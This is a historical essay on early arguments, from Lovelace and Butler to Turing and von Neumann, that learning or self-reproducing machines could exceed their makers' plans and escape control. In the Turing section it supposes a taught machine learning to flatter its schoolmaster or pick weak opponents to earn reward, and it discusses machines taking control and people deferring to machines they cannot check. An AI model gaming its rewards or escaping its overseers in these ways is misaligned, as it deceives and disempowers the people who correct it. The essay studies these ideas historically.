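# Early arguments that intelligent machines would develop beyond their makers' intentions and designs

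## The belief that machines do only what they are told

Between about 1948 and 1970, a handful of mathematicians, engineers and writers argued that a machine able to learn, invent or redesign itself would go beyond what its makers had planned. The best known are the British mathematician Alan Turing, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, the statistician I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They did not form a school. Some expected machines to surprise their makers, others expected machines to outdo them, and a few thought people might lose the ability to stop the machines. But they all argued against the belief, common among the people who built and sold computers, that a machine can do only what somebody has told it to do.

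### Lovelace, Hartree and the slogan

The usual source for this belief is a note by Ada Lovelace on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculator that her collaborator Charles Babbage designed to run on punched cards like those that controlled the Jacquard loom. Babbage was building a large model when he died in 1871, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, but no full-scale engine followed. In 1843 Lovelace published an English translation of an article on the engine by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, and added her own *Notes by the Translator*. In them she sought to prevent "exaggerated ideas" of what the engine could do. She wrote in the last note that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow a mathematical analysis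 but not anticipate a mathematical truth. Turing later named this view Lady Lovelace's objection.

Lovelace's wording is more careful than others' use of it. It does not include the word "only", and elsewhere in the notes she credited the engine with a good deal. She observed that it could solve a problem nobody had worked through, so long as somebody knew the series of operations. Her example was the elimination of nine unknowns from ten equations, where three cards, used repeatedly, could replace 330. The engine could take one of two courses depending on whether an intermediate result was zero. It might compose music, if the relations of harmony could be expressed in a form it could handle. One might even make up laws for a series, set the engine to work on them, and get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she thought this hardly more than "philosophical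 amusement". Even if the mechanism was unerring, the cards might "give it wrong orders". Lovelace supposed, then, that the cards account for the engine's results, but not that whoever prepares the cards knows those results in advance.

A century later the physicist Douglas Hartree reached much the same position as Lovelace before he had read her. In November 1946 the newspapers were full of "electronic brains". In New Zealand, *The Press* reported a speech in which Admiral Mountbatten spoke of a "revolution of the mind" (*An "Electronic Brain"*, 1946). Hartree supported computers and had helped Manchester get the money for its computing laboratory, but he thought such talk would mislead the layman. He wrote to *The Times* that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators (quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024). In a 1949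 book he cited Lovelace's sentence in support. He explained that the designer and the operator do all the thinking beforehand, and the machine follows their instructions exactly, even where the instructions involve something like judgment.

Gonçalves quotes the less well-known passage that follows at length in *Can machines think?*, a history of the controversy behind Turing's 1950 paper. In it, Hartree allowed that engineers might one day build equipment with the electronic equivalent of a conditioned reflex, which could serve as a basis for learning, and he called the question "stimulating and exciting". He denied only that the machines "constructed or projected at the time had this property". Gonçalves takes this to be partly an answer to Turing, who had already told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine might alter its own instructions. If so, it is a mild answer, because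 Hartree's version of Lovelace's objection describes the machines of the 1940s and gives no reason why later ones should be the same. Hartree also had a political worry, and told the *Daily Telegraph* that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". In *Lady Lovelace’s Objection*, Gonçalves draws a parallel between the two men's views of computers and their views of postwar Britain.

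Customers heard a version without the concession. The trade publication IT Jungle (2014) reports that orders for IBM's 701 dried up once buyers began to fear for their own jobs, and that the company then sent out its salesmen to say that "computers can only do what we program them to do". This is a late retelling and may be embellished. But it fits the campaign that the historian Ensmenger (2010) describes in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, in which IBM tried, from the early 1950s on, to assure the public that computers were not about to take over. In 1957 the company helped to sponsor *Desk Set*, a comedy in which the computer that threatens a library's staff turns out to be a dim and harmless servant.

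By 1964 the doctrine was commonplace in business journalism. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told readers of *Fortune* that a computer "still must be told not merely what to do, but how", and that its conclusions follow logically from its data and program. Arthur Samuel of IBM had defended the same view against Wiener a few years before. Yet Burck also mentioned, among the reasons for public unease, that a computer can sometimes act in a way its programmer does not expect. The two claims are consistent, because a conclusion can follow from a set of instructions without anyone having drawn it. The doctrine is true only as an account of where a machine's steps come from, and is false if it means that the programmer knows what the steps will be, for reasons Lovelace had given in 1843.

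### Butler's machines

Samuel Butler had put forward a quite different view about eighty years before Hartree wrote to *The Times*. Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, read *On the Origin of Species* in 1860 or 1861, according to Jones (1912). On 13 June 1863 he published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor of *The Press* in Christchurch, under the name "Cellarius". *Butler and Mesopotamia* (Primrose, 1960) traces his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) to this letter, which grew into the chapters called "The Book of the Machines".

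Butler proposed that machines evolve through human selection. He argued that machinery, from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, had developed far faster than any animal. "Subservience to the use of man" plays the role for machines that natural selection plays for living things, because people improve the useful ones and let the rest die out, as watches might one day replace clocks. Each improvement adds to the "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will be to machines what intellect has been to us. Meanwhile, more and more people spend their lives tending machines. Butler predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well fed and kindly treated but no longer in charge.

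The one obstacle Butler saw was that machines could not reproduce without human help. He expected people to remove it, since they already used machines to help make machines and had every interest in taking this further. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that any objection that this was impossible would show that human servitude to machines had already begun.

Butler's letter is at least half a joke (it imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but the mechanism it describes is worth taking seriously and is entirely compatible with Lovelace's view. Every machine in the story could do exactly what somebody ordered, and the outcome could still be one that nobody ordered, because it is the sum of many separate improvements, each of which somebody wanted. The weak step is the comparison with animals. Breeders have selected horses and dogs for usefulness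 over thousands of years without losing control of them, and by the same reasoning selection for usefulness ought to make machines tamer. His argument therefore also depends on people coming to rely on machines so much that they cannot give them up, and he offers little evidence for this beyond the number of people already at work tending them.

Readers of the 1950s had also met the idea in fiction. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, includes two works from before the computer debate. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), the robots grow in power and intelligence until they kill every human but one. In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines built "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" follow that rule so thoroughly that they interfere in everything people do and lobotomise those who resist.

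### Instructions in memory

The stored-program computer changed the dispute. In the Analytical Engine, the orders come from cards and the numbers stand on columns of discs, so arithmetic on the columns does not change the cards. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data and in the same kind of code. This design comes from the universal machine that Turing described in 1936. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* explains it as a single machine of fixed structure that changes its task by using coded instructions in its memory. The first electronic computer to work this way ran at Manchester in June 1948.

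An instruction in memory is itself a number, so the machine can do arithmetic on it. Suppose location 20 holds the code for "add the number in location 100 to the total". If another instruction adds 1 to that code, location 20 then holds "add the number in location 101 to the total". By repeating these two instructions a thousand times, the machine sums a table of a thousand numbers. It carries out a thousand different additions, though the programmer wrote only the first.

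That program surprises nobody, because its author can foresee every change. This is not so when the changes depend on what the machine encounters. For example, a program might forecast rain by multiplying the day's air pressure by a stored number, and raise or lower that number after each wrong forecast. Its instructions never change, but after a year its forecasts depend on that year's weather, and no one could predict them from the original program alone. Whether a machine rewrites its instructions or only adjusts the numbers they use matters little to the dispute, because in both cases its later behaviour comes partly from something other than its author.

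A defender of the slogan can correctly answer that the rule for making changes is itself an instruction, so the machine is still doing as it was told, but this concedes most of the opposing argument. Turing accepted in 1947 that machines carry out their instructions, but denied that this limits them to jobs people have thought out in detail. By the mid-1950s Oliver Selfridge, who worked on pattern recognition at M.I.T., was proposing programs that would build new patterns from old ones and fresh data, keeping those that did best on a measure he called "hedony". *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* recounts that he thought such machines might come to act in ways their creators had neither programmed nor anticipated.

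In 1950 computers did arithmetic, and there was little evidence of machine intelligence. The Spectator (1949) marvelled that the EDSAC, the new machine at Cambridge, could multiply two ten-digit numbers in a two-hundredth of a second, but repeated a warning that it was not a mechanical brain. Opinion was still divided on whether computers could think. Edmund Berkeley, a computer consultant, argued in *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (1949) that the power to handle information with skill and speed is very similar to the power of a brain. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) reported that Howard Aiken of Harvard was "infuriated" by the suggestion that a computer could think.

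Fifteen years later, people making these arguments could cite working programs. Burck's 1964 survey includes one that proved theorems in logic, one that answered questions in English about American League baseball, and one that predicted, down to the number of shares, what an investment officer would buy for his clients' portfolios. Samuel regularly lost to his own checkers program. But chess programs played no better than an advanced novice, and researchers had made little progress in getting machines to form concepts. The number of computers was growing faster than their abilities. Ensmenger gives about 5,400 in the United States in 1960 and more than 74,000 by 1970.

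### Results, aims and structure

People who disputed whether a machine could go beyond its makers often meant different things. A machine's *design* is what its makers specify when they build or program it. Their *intention* is what they want it to do, which they may specify badly. *Control* is the ability to notice what the machine is doing and correct it in time. A machine may produce results that nobody foresaw, pursue aims that nobody meant to give it, or acquire a structure that nobody designed. None of these necessarily means that anyone has lost control of it.

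The Logic Theory Program, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon introduced in 1956, searched for proofs of theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. At least once it found a proof that its makers had not known, and that was shorter and more elegant than the one in the book. But Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted the program to find proofs, and they could check the result at leisure. Surprise alone does not mean that people have lost control of a machine, since ordinary calculations also give answers that people did not already know.

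Machines acquire unintended aims when their instructions differ from what their makers meant. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses the later term "perverse instantiation" for a system that achieves its task in an unexpected and bad way. For example, an office program ordered to reduce the number of unpaid invoices might delete them. It would have done as it was told, but its aim, a shorter list, would not be the one the office had in mind. A clerk who noticed the next morning could still restore the invoices from a copy and reword the order. *Desk Set* has a milder example, in which a technician asks the computer about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu. The machine malfunctions, and a bobby pin fixes it. Williamson's machines also follow a badly worded order, but they are frightening because nobody can get close enough to fix them.

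One machine of the period, the Perceptron of Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, had a structure that nobody designed. Random wiring connected its light sensors to a further set of units, and successful responses automatically strengthened the connections that had produced them. With practice the machine got better at recognising letters and numbers. Rosenblatt chose the rule for strengthening connections but not the strengths themselves, and no drawing showed the finished arrangement. The machine still did just what he intended, and he could switch it off.

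People can also lose control of a machine when none of these things has happened. A machine may do exactly what its makers specified and wanted, yet work too fast for anyone to catch a mistake in the order, or be so necessary that nobody dares to stop it. Butler's closing remark about servitude concerns the second possibility, and it would hold even for machines with no aims. An argument based on surprising results, mistaken aims or self-made structure therefore can't establish loss of control unless it also explains why people would not notice in time, or why noticing would not help them.

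## Turing: machines that are taught rather than programmed

Turing thought the practical way to make an intelligent machine was to build a simple one and teach it, and that the teacher would often not know what was going on inside it. He published the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in the philosophical journal *Mind*. About a year later, he described the machine in more detail and its consequences in more alarming terms in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He gave a third version, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951.

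In these texts, Turing argued with some care that a taught machine will do things its makers did not plan and cannot follow in detail. His claim that such machines will eventually take control is much weaker, and he gave it only three sentences at the end of the *'51 Society* talk.

### Two replies to Lovelace

The 1950 paper is famous for the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. But by Gonçalves's count in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Turing spent about three of the paper's 28 pages proposing the game and more than eighteen answering objections and describing learning machines. Lovelace's objection comes up in both later parts, and he answered it differently each time.

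In his first reply, Turing agreed with Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself. But he pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that did have this ability. It might have had the ability "in a sense" without Lovelace or Babbage realising. This argument assumes that some machine can think for itself, so it shows only that the engine was as capable in principle as later computers. Turing then answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". He blamed the objection on the mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at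 once.

The mistake is real, but Turing's own carelessness is a poor example of it, because a more careful man would not have been surprised. A better example elsewhere in his paper is a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. That program was a mystery only to people who had not written it. In a BBC talk a week before Turing's, however, his former teacher Max Newman said that programs of moderate length can lead to operations so complex that "even the composer cannot predict what course the calculations will take" (quoted in Allan Jones, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, 2004).

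Turing's second reply, in the last part of the paper, concerns learning. Someone using a computer for ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of its state at every moment, but the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This reply is much stronger than the first, because the ignorance no longer comes from haste. Turing added that the teacher may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, as a schoolteacher can without knowing anything about brains. He also considered the objection that a machine's rules of operation must already specify how it will react to any experience, and so can never change. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

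Turing explained most clearly in the BBC talk how far he agreed with Lovelace. He granted that a machine does only what we order it to do, because any departure from its orders would be a breakdown. But he denied that whoever gives the orders must know what they will lead to. Ten days earlier Hartree had told the same audience that a machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Jones presents the two men as giving opposite verdicts on Lovelace, and they did disagree about her dictum as people usually understood it. But Turing could have accepted Hartree's sentence as it stands. He and Hartree differed on how much the programmer must have thought out beforehand.

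### Jefferson and the sonnet

A critic could still say that the surprise happens in the person and is no credit to the machine. Turing thought this led back to an objection from Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester. In his 1949 Lister Oration, Jefferson said he would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He called making a machine signal pleasure or grief "an easy contrivance". Like Hartree, Jefferson also had a political worry. *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) quotes him as warning that comparing thought to the working of machines encourages political dogmas "inimical to man's happiness" and wears away religious belief.

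Turing replied that, taken to its limit, Jefferson's standard means you can know that a machine thinks only by being the machine. The same would be true of other people, yet nobody applies the standard to them. Examiners find out whether a student understands a poem by asking about it. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet said "a summer's day" when "a winter's day" would scan as well, and the machine answering that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. If the machine could keep giving answers like this, he doubted that Jefferson would still call it "an easy contrivance". He granted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but did not think we had to solve it before deciding whether machines can think.

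Jefferson's objection bears more on whether machines deserve to be called minds than on whether they can exceed their makers' plans. Turing's answer doesn't settle whether a machine that exceeded those plans would feel anything, but one that felt nothing could still write a program nobody had foreseen or win a game its maker would have lost.

### An atomic pile

In the last part of the paper, Turing restated Lovelace's objection by comparing the machine to a piano string. A person injects an idea, and the machine responds and then falls quiet, as the string does after a hammer strikes it. He then compared the machine to an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters the pile splits an atom and releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. In a small pile most of the neutrons escape and the disturbance dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance grows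 until it destroys the pile.

Size can matter abruptly because the total number of neutrons rises steeply as the average number each one produces approaches one. If each neutron leads on average to half a new one, a single neutron produces a total of two, counting itself (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). At an average of 0.9 the total is ten, at 0.99 it is a hundred, and at one or more it has no limit. Turing suggested that most human minds are below the critical point, so that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, which he called "supercritical", an idea may set off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too.

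The comparison is an attractive reply to Lovelace because she could be right about every small machine and wrong about a larger one of the same kind. But it gives no reason to think that ideas in a machine multiply at all, or that size makes them do so. Even if they did multiply, many of them might be bad. Turing himself described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument. John von Neumann had also been working on a threshold, for machines that build other machines.

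### The child machine

Turing had a practical reason to prefer teaching. He guessed that a machine would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well, and he wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years would produce about that many digits if they discarded nothing, so he wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

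Turing proposed to program a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Nobody would get the child machine right the first time, so the experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

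Turing proposed to do part of the teaching with rewards and punishments. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely. He had taught one machine a few things this way, but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing each word, and was hit for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing concluded that the teacher also needs to be able to give orders in a language.

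Turing's account of how the machine would obey these orders has received less attention than the imitation game, though it bears more directly on control. The machine would store propositions and automatically carry out any command it classed as well established. If it had stored "Everything that teacher says is true" and the teacher told it to do its homework, it would infer that the command was well established and start the homework. Turing would put some prohibitions in the same form, as advice within the system instead of rules built into it. He compared them to telling somebody not to go too near the edge of an unfenced cliff.

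So the machine's good behaviour depends on what is in its store. Turing expected the machine to generalise from experience and so produce some of the propositions that guided its reasoning. He also observed that learned processes never give completely certain results, since otherwise they could not be unlearned. A machine might therefore unlearn its obedience, though Turing did not say so. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and "modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively", which he thought possible in the near future.

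### The schoolmaster's machine

The *'51 Society* talk contains a more definite design. Turing set out to question the common claim that you cannot make a machine to think for you. He imagined a machine that understands English and, having no hands or feet, spends most of its time playing chess, Go and perhaps bridge. People type remarks to it on a keyboard, and it types remarks back.

The machine's memory is a chronological list of everything anyone has said to it, everything it has said, and every move it has made in its games. It also has what Turing called "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically, with the times they came up, and another patterns of stones on the Go board. To choose what to do, the machine looks up features of the present situation in the indexes, finds what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad, and chooses accordingly.

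Suppose a pattern on the Go board has come up five times. The machine attacked three times, with good results twice, and defended twice, with bad results both times, so it will now attack. Where the indications conflict, Turing thought a crude rule would do at first, such as choosing the option with the most indications in its favour. Later the machine might investigate for itself how best to settle such conflicts and adopt a better rule. By then its memory might also include parts of its own past configurations, so that it could look up what it had been thinking as well as what it had done.

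In Turing's scheme, a schoolmaster defines which outcomes are favourable by using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time, the machine would come to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they had regularly accompanied pleasure or pain. It might find signs of the schoolmaster's anger so ominous that he would no longer need to "apply the cane".

Turing mentioned this as a convenience, but it can also give a machine an aim that nobody intended. A schoolmaster who always types "well done" before pressing the pleasure key may intend the machine to value good play, but the evidence in its indexes gives it equal reason to value the words. It might then learn to get them by flattering the schoolmaster or picking weak opponents. Turing's learning rule does not distinguish what the teacher was rewarding from whatever else was present at the time.

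### Why arranging the lessons is cheating

Turing also specified that the machine should be taught by a highly competent schoolmaster who is interested in the project but has no detailed knowledge of how the machine works. The mechanic who built it may not teach, but he may keep it running and, if he suspects a fault, return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there.

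Turing wanted this separation because somebody who knew the mechanism could choose experiences so that they "automatically caused the structure of the machine to build up into a previously ...". He called this a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine. For example, a mechanic who knows how the indexes work could feed the machine a thousand invented chess games that leave it with exactly the opening moves he has in mind. The machine would appear to have learned the moves, but he would have programmed it indirectly, and Lovelace's objection would apply in full.

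Gonçalves takes the passage to mean that nobody may specially prepare a machine for the imitation game, and concludes that no practical Turing test has ever taken place. That is a strict reading, and Turing himself said he would not follow the rule while the machines were still experimental, because it served only to check the mechanic's honesty. But the rule also matters beyond testing, because if a machine has really learned something, its makers did not settle in advance what it would become and could not have guaranteed the result.

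Turing wanted each machine to make choices using a tape of random figures, half of them 0 and half 1. In 1950 he had explained that chance is useful in a search, and that learning is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. His example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The example is odd because only one number, 81, qualifies. Counting up from 51 finds it on the thirty-first try, while guessing at random takes about 150 tries on average. Guessing does better when there are many solutions, and Turing assumed this was true of learning.

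An experimenter can also use the tape to interfere with the machine's choices. In the talk, Turing supposed that somebody fixes the choice at ten particular places, and that the machine turns out well. Each choice has two equally likely results, so the chance that a machine left to its own tape makes all ten in the same way is ½¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. About one unfixed machine in 1,024 should therefore develop as far as the fixed one. Fixing the choices saves the experimenter from building about a thousand machines, but the same result could have come about without him.

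Turing admitted that the figure was rough. "Degree of development" is a matter of opinion, and the fixed machine might also have been lucky in its other choices. Other combinations of choices might work as well, in which case more than one machine in 1,024 would succeed. But the calculation shows how quickly help turns into design. Fixing twenty choices is equivalent to trying about a million machines. Fixing a hundred is equivalent to trying more than anyone could ever build, and by then the experimenter has more or less specified the result. The calculation also fits Turing's 1950 remark about rewards. A schoolmaster who has only two keys and presses them a thousand times has made at most a thousand two-way choices about a machine with perhaps a thousand million digits of storage, so most of what is in the machine must have come from elsewhere.

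### From outstripping to taking control

At the end of the talk, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible and considered the consequences. He expected opposition from religious people and from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably wrong, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, he argued, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could converse with each other to sharpen their wits. He concluded that we would have to expect them to take control "at some stage", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

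Both of Turing's reasons concern how machines would get cleverer. When a human expert dies, most of the expertise is lost, and every child starts from the beginning, whereas the machine's list of experiences only gets longer. Conversation would let one machine benefit from what another had learned. These reasons make it plausible that machines would go on improving for longer than any person can, but not that they would do so quickly or without limit. People also pass on what they learn, through conversation and books. A machine that chose by counting votes in its indexes might reach the standard of a good club player and then stop improving, however long it ran. Turing could have supported the claim about speed with his earlier remark that machines may modify their own programs, but he did not use it here.

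Even if machines outstripped people, they would not necessarily take control. The machine in the talk has a typewriter and no limbs, the schoolmaster operates the keys that determine what it finds desirable, and the mechanic can return it to an earlier state. Turing did not explain how machines would come to act on the world, why they would act against their makers' wishes, or why the schoolmaster and the mechanic would fail to stop them, all of which he needed to do to show that machines would take control.

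Turing's joke about the intellectuals comes closest to supplying the missing premise. If clever people struggle to understand what the machines are saying, they can no longer check it. If they follow the advice anyway because it has usually been good, the machines decide what happens without having to seize control. The reference to *Erewhon* suggests something similar, since *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) describes the market in that novel as driving people and machines to evolve together. On this reading, the missing premise is that people would defer to machines they could not understand. The premise is plausible, but Turing needed to argue for it.

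### The power switch and the next millennium

Turing did consider resistance in the BBC talk, where he was more cautious. He said that even if we could keep the machines in a subservient position, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not say that the machines would prevent us from doing this. His wording leaves open the possibility that people might stay in charge indefinitely, and the harm he mentions is to their pride. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, later returned to the question of turning machines off.

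Turing added that pigs or rats might supersede us too, but that we do not worry about this because we expect it to take millions of years, if it happens at all. He thought the danger from machines was closer and would almost certainly come within the next millennium, if it came at all. He called it remote but not astronomically remote, and said it was enough to cause anxiety.

In his other forecasts, he predicted much less than this. In 1950 he expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In a BBC discussion of January 1952 with Jefferson, Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, he said it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher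 Diane Proudfoot cites this remark to argue that it is a myth that he expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. The 1951 talk is harder to reconcile with her view. Jones quotes him as saying there that by the end of the century it would probably be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering, and he set no time limit on the questioning. Either he became more cautious within eight months or he had easier questions in mind in 1951.

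### How seriously he meant it

Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading passages of the 1950 paper aloud with a smile, and sometimes a giggle. One of the nine objections Turing discusses in it is that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we had better hope they are impossible. Turing thought this view was common among intellectuals, who value the power of thinking and like to believe that man is in no danger of "losing his commanding position". He offered no counterargument, and suggested they seek consolation in the transmigration of souls.

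*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) treats this irony as a deliberate method, and traces the test's demand for mastery of language to Jefferson and to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Gonçalves makes a similar case from the disputes of 1949, when opposition to Turing was strongest. He reads the imitation game as both a thought experiment and propaganda, and thinks readers who take it as a literal plan for an experiment have missed its tone. In his earlier thesis, he writes that the future Turing prophesied can be seen as a dystopia as much as a utopia. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) argues that Turing feared the powerful would try to undermine intelligent machines to protect their own dominance. If this is right, the line about machines taking control was partly a taunt aimed at people who assumed they would always give the orders.

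There is good evidence that Turing was being ironic, but it does not show that he disbelieved what he was saying. He told the readers of *Mind* that he saw no use in concealing his beliefs, and that conjectures do no harm so long as nobody mistakes them for proved facts. In all three texts he defended the claim that machines could learn to think, and he did so again in 1952 against people who disagreed with him to his face. But he predicted only once that machines would take control, in a talk he himself called heretical, with a satirical novel as his only authority. In the BBC talk he allowed that people might keep the machines down by cutting off the power. He probably thought that machines would one day outstrip us, but it is much less certain that he expected them to rule us.

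## Von Neumann: machines that build more complex machines

Turing's machine might learn things its teacher did not know, but people still had to build it. Butler had seen this dependence as the one obstacle to the rise of the machines. Von Neumann asked whether a machine could build other machines, including some more complicated than itself. He answered in a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and at greater length in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949.

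The Illinois lectures should be read with some caution. Arthur Burks, who edited them for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), had only two sets of notes and a poor typescript of a recording that no longer exists. He often had to supply his own words, and von Neumann never revised the text.

### Why a maker seemed to need to be more complicated

A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and the same seems to be true of any machine that builds another. The builder must contain a complete description of the new machine, plus equipment to read the description and carry it out, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Von Neumann called this a "degenerating tendency". If it held without exception, a machine's descendants could never be more complex than the first machine that people built.

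But living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complicated. Von Neumann observed that anyone can come to find either view obvious within a minute, though the two contradict each other. He did not think biology could resolve the conflict, because nobody understood organisms well enough. He turned instead to automata, by which he meant machines, real or on paper, that people understand completely because they made them.

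Von Neumann imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it catches when they happen to touch it. In earlier talks, in June 1948, he described eight kinds of part. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, a device that welds two parts together and a device that cuts them apart. The automaton identifies a part by testing it, for example by checking whether it carries a signal, which a girder does not. He ignored fuel and energy, and he did not ask how real matter could form such parts, though he admitted that this "may be the more important half" of the problem.

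### Builder, copier and controller

The first component, A, is a universal constructor. Given a description of any automaton, it collects the necessary parts and assembles them. The description is a chain of girders in which a side piece stands for 1 and a gap for 0. Von Neumann based the constructor on Turing's universal machine, which can imitate even a machine larger than itself from a description. A also works from a description, but its output is a machine instead of marks on a tape.

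Von Neumann also considered a device that would inspect a finished machine and copy it directly. He thought this would be harder, because a machine's parts connect in all directions and the device would have trouble keeping track of which ones it had already listed. A description in the form of a chain is easy to copy from one end to the other, so the second component, B, copies only descriptions.

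The third component, C, controls the other two. In the 1949 version, C first has B turn the description into two copies. It then has A build the machine described, which uses up one copy. Finally, C attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and releases them both. If the description is of some machine X, the result is X with its own description attached. If X is A + B + C, the automaton reproduces itself, because the process starts with A + B + C and its description and produces another A + B + C with another copy of that description.

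The machine has to use the description twice because no description can contain a complete picture of itself. Suppose a workshop had to build an exact copy of itself, including the drawings on its wall. If the drawings had to show themselves, they would need to include a small picture of the drawings, which would include a smaller picture, and so on forever. Von Neumann's description covers only A, B and C. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. Since the new machine gets its description from B, A never needs instructions for making one.

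Von Neumann argued that it was not circular to define a machine by its ability to build itself, because he had defined A, B and C to work with any description before he chose this one. None of the three can reproduce alone, and C only starts the other two and joins and separates parts.

### Adding a part

So far the product only equals its maker. Von Neumann next supposed that the description covers both A + B + C and a further part, F, which can be any machine. (He called this part F in 1948 and D in 1949.) An A + B + C that carries this longer description will produce A + B + C + F, so the offspring has a part that its parent lacked.

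Suppose that A + B + C has 1,000 parts, F has 100, and the description needs ten links for each part it covers. Counting these links as parts, the parent has 12,000 parts and the offspring has 12,100. This is a clear exception to the supposed principle. The principle was based on comparing a maker that had a description and equipment with a product that had neither, but a product can have both.

The exception is limited. The offspring's offspring will also have 12,100 parts, so the gain occurs only once, and somebody had to put F into the description. Von Neumann pointed out in 1948 that a larger product requires larger instructions. For the machines to keep getting more complicated, something must keep lengthening or changing the description.

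Von Neumann suggested one source of change, a random alteration of a single element, which he compared to a genetic mutation. If it affects A, B or C, the automaton will usually fail to reproduce completely. If it affects the description of A, B or C, the offspring will usually be sterile. But if it affects the description of F, the offspring will have a different part, F′. B copies the altered description just as it would the original, so all later generations inherit F′. He thought real self-reproduction should include this ability to pass on changes, partly because this would exclude growing crystals, which make more of themselves but which nobody regards as reproducing.

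Nobody designed F′, even though the machine follows designed rules at every step. Turing's pupil also acquires a structure that nobody designed, but it does so through experience, whereas von Neumann's machine needs no teacher or experience. An alteration is not usually an improvement, however. If F is a working clock, F′ is probably a broken one. Evolution also needs selection, and von Neumann did not describe any process that would preserve good changes and eliminate bad ones. With unlimited parts, his automata would not even have to compete for materials.

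### The threshold

From this construction von Neumann drew the broader conclusion that automata below a critical level of complication can make only simpler automata, while those above it can make others at least as complicated as themselves. In 1948 he said that complication is "probably" degenerative at the lower levels. In the 1949 text he went further, calling the threshold a "completely decisive property" of complexity and arguing that above it construction can, "if properly arranged", become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, though he had no good estimate. For comparison, he put the ENIAC, then the largest computer in existence, at about 20,000 vacuum tubes.

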